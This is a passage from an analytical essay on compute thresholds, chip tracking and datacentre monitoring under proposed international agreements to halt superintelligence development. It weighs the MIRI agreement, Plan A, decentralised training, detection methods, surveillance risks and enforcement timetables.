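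Thresholds in law are higher and much milder in effect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate it and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, requires developers to report serious safety incidents and the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The revoked American order also used 10²⁶. A developer that exceeds any of these thresholds may still train and sell the model.

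An earlier California bill, SB 1047, treated small developers differently. The version that the legislature passed in 2024, and the governor vetoed, applied to models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the computing cost more than $100 million. Its separate threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 300 times MIRI's cap on further training. Pistillo and colleagues say one advantage of compute thresholds is that they can spare small companies, academics and individual researchers, but a ban that begins at a million dollars gives up most of that advantage.

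### The argument for setting the limit low

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude on their website, If Anyone Builds It, that it would be a mistake to try to work out exactly how large a datacentre can safely be, because too low a limit only hampers a few people, while too high a limit could kill everyone.

MIRI's technical governance team explains the training thresholds more fully. It wants people to have the most advanced AI they can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and admits that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". But nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws cannot show this, partly because they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

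The team adds that the most advanced models may already be close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and the team thinks AIs could plausibly carry out frontier AI research by themselves within a couple of years. It compares governments to a driver in fog who knows a cliff is ahead but not how far, and who should brake hard.

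The team also allows for a delay of one or two years between the proposal and the agreement taking effect, during which better methods would let developers do more with 10²⁴ FLOP. Even so, it calls its threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

This reasoning depends on how much danger a lower limit removes and how much people lose by it. Suppose lowering the training limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average, and a very large economic loss would be worth accepting. If it cut the chance by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and the medical and scientific benefits of better models might well be worth more. People who also count future generations will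 value a lower limit much more in both cases.

The case for the lower limit depends on how much of the risk it would remove. A person could believe that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still doubt that a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is much safer than one of 10²⁵. Developers have already trained models far above both figures, and MIRI's team doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense. The lower ceiling therefore protects mainly against better methods, including any that someone discovers in secret. That could be a good reason for it, but it requires an estimate of how fast methods will improve, which a general estimate of the danger from superintelligence doesn't provide.

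A limit on unmonitored chips would also burden people less than a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about a few hampered people is reasonable for the chip limit, since owners could still use larger clusters under supervision. It does not fit the training ban, which would stop most progress in general-purpose AI for everyone, perhaps for decades. The case for making people declare their chips is therefore much easier to accept, and someone could support it without supporting the training ban.

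The argument also gives no basis for choosing a particular limit, because if any chance of extinction outweighed any loss, a limit of 10²² FLOP, or of one chip, would be as justified as the numbers MIRI chose. Scher and colleagues chose less strict limits because they give weight to the losses, and they describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study. They also distinguish their aim from that of people who want no model ever to surpass today's, for instance because they fear for jobs. They would in principle allow more capable models, but they recommend staying below the present frontier because they cannot tell how much more capable models could safely become.

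### Why the limit is not lower than 16

Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to leave ordinary people alone. Very few individuals own hardware worth $500,000, and a few old games consoles would not reach the limit. They also think the amount of training 16 H100s can do in a realistic time is probably acceptable, as long as the agreement restricts research into better methods.

The other reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments could easily find a datacentre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible to enforce.

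Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI agreement. They argue that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, governments could still monitor declared facilities and track new chips from the factory, although at greater expense. The search for chips that somebody already owns and has hidden would fail first. This weakens the claim that a low limit is the cautious choice, because a secret project might ignore a limit that honest owners would obey, and other governments could feel safer than they were.

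Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and say they gave ease of monitoring little priority when choosing their thresholds. The agreement would let its technical body lower the limit later, for example to eight. They also suggest that governments could begin with the largest sites, consolidating those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods before they had to look for small clusters, but it would also give states that wanted to cheat time to hide their chips.

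## The case for regulating only datacentres

Since small collections of chips are the hardest to find, governments could give up looking for them and regulate only large datacentres. Homes, small offices and most university departments would then fall outside the rules. Whether this could still prevent superintelligence depends on how much computing power people can put together outside those datacentres.

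None of the main proposals would regulate ordinary home computers today. The MIRI agreement would cover more than what most people would call a datacentre, because three servers in an office would exceed its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A lighter rule might set the limit at 1,000 H100s, which cost about $30 million at 2025 prices.

### Why large sites might be enough

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier training needs computing on a scale that outsiders can detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that a handful of companies own the large sites, so a regulator would have few owners to deal with.

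Home internet connections are also too slow for ordinary training methods, in which the chips update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. A typical home can upload about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model like the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary methods would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers have found methods that need much less communication, but training over the internet remains harder than training in a datacentre.

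Large companies may soon split a single training run between several datacentres because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts in total at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would still use about as much power as a very large aluminium smelter, so a rule for datacentres would cover all of them. Inspectors would have to add up the computing done at each site.

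Policing home computers would be far more intrusive than policing datacentres. An inspector can visit a company's datacentre under the terms of a licence, but checking home computers would mean entering private houses or monitoring the programs people run. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. Monitoring them would also put governments in dispute with almost everyone who owns a computer, rather than with a few technology companies.

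### Home computers compared with an H100

The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims that tracking AI chips would have few side effects because the chips are so specialised. It originally supported this by claiming that an H100 chip has tens to thousands of times the performance of "consumer CPUs", the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

A critic objected online that this was the wrong comparison, because the prohibition would first affect people who own powerful graphics cards, and an H100 is nowhere near a thousand times better than those. Another reader pointed out that even in a laptop, the graphics processor provides most of the computing power.

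One of the passage's writers replied that their source had measured CPUs, and that they had since added a footnote saying so. The writer agreed that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer card is probably less than tenfold, and guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most laptops at AI work, though no good published measurements exist. The writer also expected a treaty to control Nvidia's desktop AI cards, which are often within a factor of three of its datacentre chips. But the writer defended comparing the H100 with ordinary computers, because banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, while banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible.

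| | H100 | Gaming card | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at AI work | 1 | Roughly a tenth to a third of an H100 | Anywhere from a 300th to a third of an H100 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 16 (Nvidia RTX 5080) or 32 (RTX 5090) | Varies, usually shared with the rest of the machine |
| Link to other machines | More than 25 gigabits per second in a datacentre | About 60 megabits per second from a typical home | The same |

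Gaming cards come close to the H100 in speed, but they are further behind in memory capacity and furthest behind in the links between machines. An RTX 5080 does about as many ordinary arithmetic operations per second as an H100, though the H100 is faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses and at moving data in and out of memory. The MIRI agreement would treat two machines as a single cluster only if they were linked at 25 gigabits per second or more, which is more than 400 times the upload speed of a typical home.

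The original comparison therefore exaggerated how special the chips are, but the conclusion that a treaty would barely affect households holds for now. At these speeds, matching 16 H100s would take roughly 50 to 160 gaming cards in one place. Matching their memory would take 40 RTX 5090s. Few households own more than one or two gaming cards.

A rule that exempts consumer hardware must also define it. American export controls distinguish chips designed or marketed for datacentres from those sold to consumers. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* recommends keeping that distinction for now, because chip designers could easily get around any precise technical definition proposed so far. But a manufacturer could also get around the current distinction by changing how it markets a chip. The MIRI agreement mostly avoids the problem by adding up the chips' computing speed,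 whatever use they were sold for.

### Alexander's comparison with prescription drugs

Many readers of Plan A, which would put AI chips under joint American and Chinese control, complained that it would require a global surveillance state. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Their factories register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies must prove they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult.

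These rules annoy doctors and patients, who fill in forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and Alexander sees no sign that the rules have made the country a dystopia. AI chips should be easier to regulate, because fewer factories make them and the companies are larger. He guesses that Plan A would make the chip industry more tightly regulated than 95% of American industries, up from about the middle, and would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year.

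An H100 costs $40,000 by Alexander's figure, so anyone whose phone or laptop cost less can be fairly sure that it does not contain one. Combining hundreds of smaller chips would not get around the rule, because slow links and small memories make each chip much less useful than its speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used proper AI chips in different places. Plan A estimates that a frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander says that a government might conceivably enlist that many, but could not do so secretly.

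Alexander's drug comparison is reasonable for the current supply chain, but regulators of Xanax can tolerate some theft and smuggling because a few stolen pills do limited harm, whereas a single secret AI project could kill everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The comparison also depends on dangerous amounts of computing staying expensive. Alexander mentions that the ban on cocaine led to police raids, street searches and violent cartels. Chip controls would start to resemble that ban if anyone could assemble enough hardware from ordinary shops.

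The figure of 0.1% is also much less reassuring for the MIRI agreement than for Plan A. If Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, represents the frontier, 0.1% is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half of what the MIRI agreement would allow for any new model and five times its cap on further training of an existing one. On the same assumption, the estimated share of the world's phones and computers that would have to be organised falls from 5–10% to one or two in every 10,000. Organising that many in secret would still be very hard, but the difficulty is a much weaker safeguard than the original estimate implies.

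### How far distributed training has come

Several companies already train models on chips in many places connected by the internet. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that nothing fundamental prevents volunteers from doing the same, although internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a datacentre. Pluralis builds such systems, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. But Epoch AI, which has no such product, also concluded in December 2025 that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible.

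Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier models had used. The fastest active network it found, Templar, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than one of the largest datacentres. At that speed, Templar would pass the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days.

Distributed training runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030, mainly because the networks would struggle to recruit enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses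 about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from these comparisons that distributed runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size.

Spreading a training run across sites also wastes computing. Going from one site to eight harms the result as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the computing of a centralised one, though nobody has tested this at that scale.

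Epoch AI compares decentralised training networks with a frontier that is growing fivefold a year. A ban would stop legal training from growing, so a secret network would only have to catch up with a fixed level. If the networks' training runs kept growing twentyfold a year, they would go from the size of the largest in 2025 to the size of Grok 4 in a little over two years.

That pace is very unlikely to continue under a ban, though. The existing networks recruit in public, and their operators are companies that governments could order to stop. Many members contribute AI chips, which would become harder to buy if governments tracked new ones from the factory. People gave their computers' spare time to Folding@home to help find medicines, but presumably far fewer would do so for an illegal attempt at superintelligence. Bitcoin is a more worrying comparison, because it paid strangers to take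 part.

The more plausible danger is a government that already owns many modest sites and could order its staff to keep quiet. It would not have to find volunteers, and it could give the sites better network connections than homes have. An inspector who found one site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger training run. A rule that covered only big datacentres would miss such a project entirely, while a low limit on cluster size would at least force the government to use more and smaller sites, each of which someone might report.

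A rule that covered only a few of the largest datacentres would leave most of the world's AI computing unregulated. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, of which the largest datacentre held about 300,000, or less than 2%. Most of the rest is in other datacentres, so a rule that began at 1,000 or 10,000 chips could cover much of it.

### When home hardware becomes powerful enough to matter

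The MIRI limit is a fixed amount of computing, and computing keeps getting cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten gives for chips, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035. The limit would then begin to affect enthusiasts who build powerful machines at home, including those who buy second-hand server parts, as well as institutions. A prohibition might slow the fall in prices by discouraging investment in better AI chips, but demand for games and other uses would continue.

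Plan A deals with the same problem by monitoring the world's total stock of consumer hardware. Alexander says this stock would double in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Before then, governments might need to cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI. A cap would make laptops more expensive, but buyers would not need a licence to own one.

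The redesign would be difficult because graphics and AI training both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that was useless for training might also be poor at games. Manufacturers could instead make powerful chips run only approved programs. Phones and games consoles already have this restriction, and most people accept it, but those who dislike it can buy an open computer instead. If the law removed that option, many people would reasonably see it as a loss of freedom, even if nobody inspected their homes.

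Scher and colleagues would rather keep home hardware from becoming dangerous than regulate it. They accept that if training methods kept improving at past rates, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring datacentres would no longer be enough. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict AI research. Their agreement would spare people who own ordinary computers partly by restricting the much smaller number who study AI.

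### Surveillance and authoritarian rule

Keeping inspectors out of homes protects privacy less than it seems to, because much of what people do with AI runs in datacentres. A critic of the AI Futures Project argued in July 2026 that Plan A would give governments physical access to the unencrypted data passing through almost every AI system. In the future the plan describes, people rely on AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read this data could follow nearly everything important.

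Plan A calls for some services that keep no record of what consumers ask. The critic replied that the plan reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for fully private services, while allowing up to 100 billion without that protection. The plan also contains elaborate measures to stop governments from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

One of Plan A's authors answered that the less cooperative alternatives would be worse, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The author conceded that only a complete stop could plausibly raise less worry about surveillance, but said Plan A would still work if it allowed far more private use and did not ban new models that anyone can download. Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that the governments carrying out any such plan could drop the privacy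 safeguards and keep the rest, and would have every reason to do so.

The MIRI agreement does better on this point because it would let people keep running published models on their own unmonitored hardware. Nobody would be training much better ones, so a model at home would not fall far behind those in the datacentres. Most people's everyday AI services, however, would run on chips in monitored facilities, and the inspectors' access would depend on how well governments designed and limited the monitoring.

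Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that much of this surveillance already exists. Banks identify the parties to ordinary payments, and in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity and security of certain customers, with hardly any public protest. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI admitted that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to tell the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. These examples make it hard to argue that inspecting chip factories would be a new kind of tyranny. They also show governments and companies using their access to private information for new purposes, which is what the critics fear.

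Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse several parts of their agreement, including the centralised hardware, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present race is more dangerous because, without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made, and they would be hard to remove. A halt would give societies time to create institutions that could prevent this. Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries.

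This reply is most convincing to readers who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers might control it. The danger of a tiny ruling group arises only if somebody can make a superintelligence obey, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do with present methods. On their view, the race would kill everyone, which is clearly worse than a risk of authoritarian government. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming will not be persuaded by either danger, and will see drawbacks but no benefit in the new powers.

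Even for them, it shows only that the agreement would be less bad than the race. It doesn't show that governments would give up their powers when the danger had passed, and the agreement could last for decades. It also does little to address who would hold those powers. The initial Executive Council would consist of the United States and China, and a Chinese citizen could not vote out a government that used inspections to identify dissidents. Control by several countries would restrain one government's abuses against another, but might do little to protect the people each government rules.

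A datacentre-only rule would reduce some of these risks, since officials would have no reason to search small offices or trace individual chips. It would not reduce the risk from monitoring large AI services, which serve most users. What inspectors can read inside a datacentre therefore matters at least as much for privacy as how small a cluster the law covers.

### How long a datacentre-only rule would last

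A rule that ignored sites with fewer than 1,000 H100s could not enforce the MIRI agreement's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s would pass that limit in 12 days, but would take about three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and 16 years to match Grok 4's training compute. The rule could therefore work only alongside a training limit near or above the present frontier, and only if models below that limit were safe.

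How long regulating only datacentres would work depends on how much computing a superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. Suppose it would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, the cap Aguirre proposes. Suppose also that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. The table shows how long it would be before a two-year run on various amounts of hardware could produce a superintelligence.

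| Hardware outside the rules | FLOP in a two-year run | Years until that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 100 H100s | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| 16 H100s | 10²⁴ | 6.3 |
| One gaming card, at a third of an H100 | 2 × 10²² | 10 |

If superintelligence required only 10²⁶ FLOP, every figure in the last column would be about two years shorter. If methods improved threefold every two years instead of every year, perhaps because governments restricted research, the figures would double. The last row overstates what the gaming card could do, because the card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But the figures are for hardware at a single site, so a secret network that successfully combined several sites would shorten these times.

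On these assumptions, governments could leave home computers unregulated for about a decade, or longer if research slowed, but clusters of 1,000 chips for only two or three years. Exempting these clusters might be acceptable during a short pause, or in the first stage of a treaty while inspectors learned to find smaller sites.

The AI Futures Project's plan would have to last only until 2040, but the project still expects that governments may need to restrict consumer hardware before then. Regulating datacentres alone would be enough for a halt of several decades only if governments also stopped most progress in training methods and kept powerful chips from becoming common household goods.

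## Finding the chips that already exist

Factories make AI chips so quickly that the chips in use today will soon be a small part of the world's total. Some plans for controlling AI hardware therefore track only new chips, starting at the factory. Scher and colleagues think this leaves a serious gap, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Suppose a government secretly keeps 10,000 H100s. They would be 0.05% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and 0.005% if the total later grew to 200 million, but they would work just as fast. On the MIRI proposal's assumptions about speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the ban begins, in 28 hours, and a run a hundred times larger in about four months.

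The share matters more to a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival. One of Plan A's authors has argued that 100,000 secret chips would bring little advantage under that plan, because the declared projects would have so many more. They might bring a real advantage if everyone else had dismantled theirs. Under the MIRI agreement, declared datacentres would keep their chips but could not use them for large training runs, so a secret project would have no bigger legal project to compete with.

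Scher and colleagues also doubt that a voluntary scheme would work. Some owners would refuse to hand over their chips, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding some back. Software could not locate the withheld chips either, because current chips would need an update to report their location, and an owner could decline to install it.

### How many chips there are and who has them

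The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's newer database of chip owners, put the stock at 20.2 million chips, though this figure is probably in H100-equivalents.

A few companies own most existing AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government could in principle account for most of the world's stock by asking them for their inventories.

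Finding the buildings takes more work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company, but had identified the facilities that hold only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with legal powers should do much better. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a named company, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

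These ownership figures are estimates. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its datacentre revenue, then divided up that revenue using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. It did not track individual chips from seller to buyer. The method gives a rough count of the chips Microsoft owns, but a few thousand could be stolen without changing the result.

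### What Article V would require

Under Article V of the MIRI agreement, anyone with a covered chip cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents) would report it to their government. Each government would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every such cluster in its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register to the agreement's technical body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days.

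Inspectors would install seals and cameras in datacentres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to larger sites. Owners could not avoid this by splitting a cluster. To encourage them to come forward, governments might buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity at the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires fair compensation.

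They want to concentrate the chips because current ones are too insecure to monitor remotely with confidence, so inspectors need physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 datacentres of all kinds drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 100 H100s. Inspectors could not watch that many sites continuously, but they might manage several hundred large ones. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

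A government that wanted to move registered chips would have to give 14 days' notice, wait for the technical body to approve the transfer and let inspectors watch. In an emergency, it could move them first and report the move as soon as it could. A government might abuse this exception, although the technical body would check afterwards that the chips had gone where the government said.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. Otherwise an owner could write off a thousand chips as defective, remove them from the register and repair them later.

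Arms-control treaties have used most of these steps. The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their large warships, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START. Countries have declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These precedents are encouraging for declarations and inspections, but less so for the search for chips, because a few racks of chips are much easier to hide than a battleship.

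### What each method can find

Sales records are the best starting point. Chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers know whom they sold to over the past few years, and investigators can compare those lists with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues think even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Sales records become less useful as chips change hands, and they miss smuggled chips. China alone may have received between 100,000 and a million of those.

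Electricity use is harder to avoid. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. Ten thousand draw 7 megawatts, and 100,000 draw 70. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a datacentre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, because servers, cooling and other equipment also need electricity.

A site with 100,000 chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. At 10,000 chips, the electricity company would notice the load but might not know what it was for. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power constantly, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to all sites with unusually high consumption, including smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about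 as much power as a site with 100 chips. A foreign government would also need the local electricity companies to hand over their records.

Governments can collect satellite images without anyone's permission. These images can show a datacentre under construction, and infrared images may help identify one in use, because chips that run constantly keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI datacentres from other datacentres, and may not distinguish datacentres from other industrial buildings.

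Cooling equipment is the best clue to what a building contains. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 has nothing distinctive visible from outside. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their estimate of 10,000 rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

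An inspection can establish whether a building is a large datacentre, since anyone who walks into one can recognise it. But inspectors need a reason to choose one building over thousands of others, so inspections mostly confirm what other methods suggest.

A datacentre needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal a site that is missing from the register. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be fairly common, because governments would adopt such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. That seems plausible for a large project, but a cluster of 100 chips might need only a few trusted staff. To find clusters of that size, police could investigate the black market or pose as buyers and sellers. Owners might also give up their chips for a good price.

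The estimates of detectability in this table assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site.

| H100s | Power for the chips | Power for the whole site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find, by Scher and colleagues | How easy to find, by Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 22 kW | 2 years | Challenging | No estimate |
| 100 | 70 kW | 140 kW | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Nothing distinctive outside |
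| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 14 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 140 MW | 3 hours | Easy | Detectable |

Larger clusters are easier to find, but they can also complete a forbidden training run sooner. Investigators would have months to look for 100 chips before anyone could finish such a run on them, but they would have to find 10,000 chips before training began.

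### The timetable

An appendix to the MIRI proposal sets out a schedule for the search. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. By the proposal's estimate, most of the world's chips would come under monitoring quickly, because most are in a few large datacentres, but most clusters would take much longer to find.

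Each deadline is close to the time that the smallest cluster in its group would need for a forbidden run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, for instance, would need 12 days, and authorities should find it by day 10. But a cluster of 5,000 H100s in the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, about eight days before the deadline. Scher and colleagues partly address this by asking governments to locate all clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect.

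The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments only 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. A country that took two years over its smallest clusters, as the appendix allows, would be breaking the agreement for most of that time. Two years is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues admit that moving chips may take longer than finding them, because some countries would first have to build more datacentre space. Negotiators could resolve the conflict by requiring owners to declare their chips within 120 days and giving governments longer to find undeclared chips.

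Even the 120-day deadline for the register would leave time for a violation. Someone with 100 undeclared H100s who started training on the day the agreement took effect could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days.

A single run of that size would probably not be a disaster, since companies have already trained much larger models. Even if the same 100 chips trained one model for ten years, they would reach only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. Small hidden clusters are therefore dangerous mainly if training methods improve greatly or someone links many of them together. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months, so finding the few large secret sites matters far more at first than finding every small one.

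### When a government is hiding the chips

Most of these methods work best for a government searching its own territory. It can demand records, question witnesses and send in the police. If the government itself has hidden the chips, other countries cannot rely on any of this. Scher gave the example of China telling the United States that its citizens had handed in their chips. The United States would not know whether this was true. He hoped that foreign observers could check the work of the police, but thought this would be hard.

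The MIRI proposal rates mandatory reporting as very useful for international verification of covered clusters of every size. That rating seems too high, since a government running a secret project would leave it out of its reports. The proposal also rates whistleblowers and black-market investigations as very useful for small clusters, which is easier to believe because neither depends on the suspected government's honesty.

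A foreign government with grounds for suspicion could ask for a challenge inspection. But in the November draft the Executive Council would have to approve it, so the American and Chinese vetoes appear to let either country block an inspection of its own suspected site. Refusing would look bad and might justify sanctions, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They treat the million or so chips that investigators might fail to trace as a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. This limit holds only if the known owners have the chips attributed to them. A government could take chips from a company whose purchases were on record, and outsiders would have to count the company's remaining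 chips to detect it.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this estimate relies on using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace the chips outside giant datacentres. But 1.5% of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would still be about 300,000, and a government that gathered them in one place could match Grok 4's training compute in under three weeks.

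Plan A describes a hypothetical secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One of its authors thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of that size, but is more confident about detection in the later stages of the plan, when governments would also have reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify what chips are doing. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the analysis of covert projects as a best guess and says that team members had differing intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. Neither this work nor Koopmanschap and Barten's gives outsiders much basis for predicting how many months a search would take.

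A large secret site is probably easiest to detect before it is switched on. The government has to divert the chips, build or convert a site, connect it to a power supply and recruit staff, and each step involves people who might reveal the project. Once the site is ready, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, leaving very little time to gather evidence and arrange an inspection. The danger is greater if the government hides its chips years before the agreement, while nobody is looking for them. Scher and colleagues think large secret AI facilities probably do not exist today, but that governments may build some as they come to see superintelligence as strategically important. They see this as a reason to start soon, and want intelligence agencies to begin searching before any treaty is signed.

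If governments controlled all new production, the hidden stock of AI chips would gradually shrink. Such chips typically stay in service for only a few years. Owners retire many of them because faster ones are available, so a secret project could probably keep its chips longer. Some would still fail, though, and the project would need replacements. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard the search for hidden chips as a problem only at the start of an agreement, provided that no new chips escape control afterwards.

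## Controls on making and selling AI chips

Even if governments found every existing AI chip, they would still have to track new ones. This should be easier than finding existing ones, because all AI chips pass through a few factories before anyone can hide them. Under the MIRI agreement, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared datacentre. No government has tried this, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the results give some idea of how well such controls work.

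### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the rest. These companies have their chips made by a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, which is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

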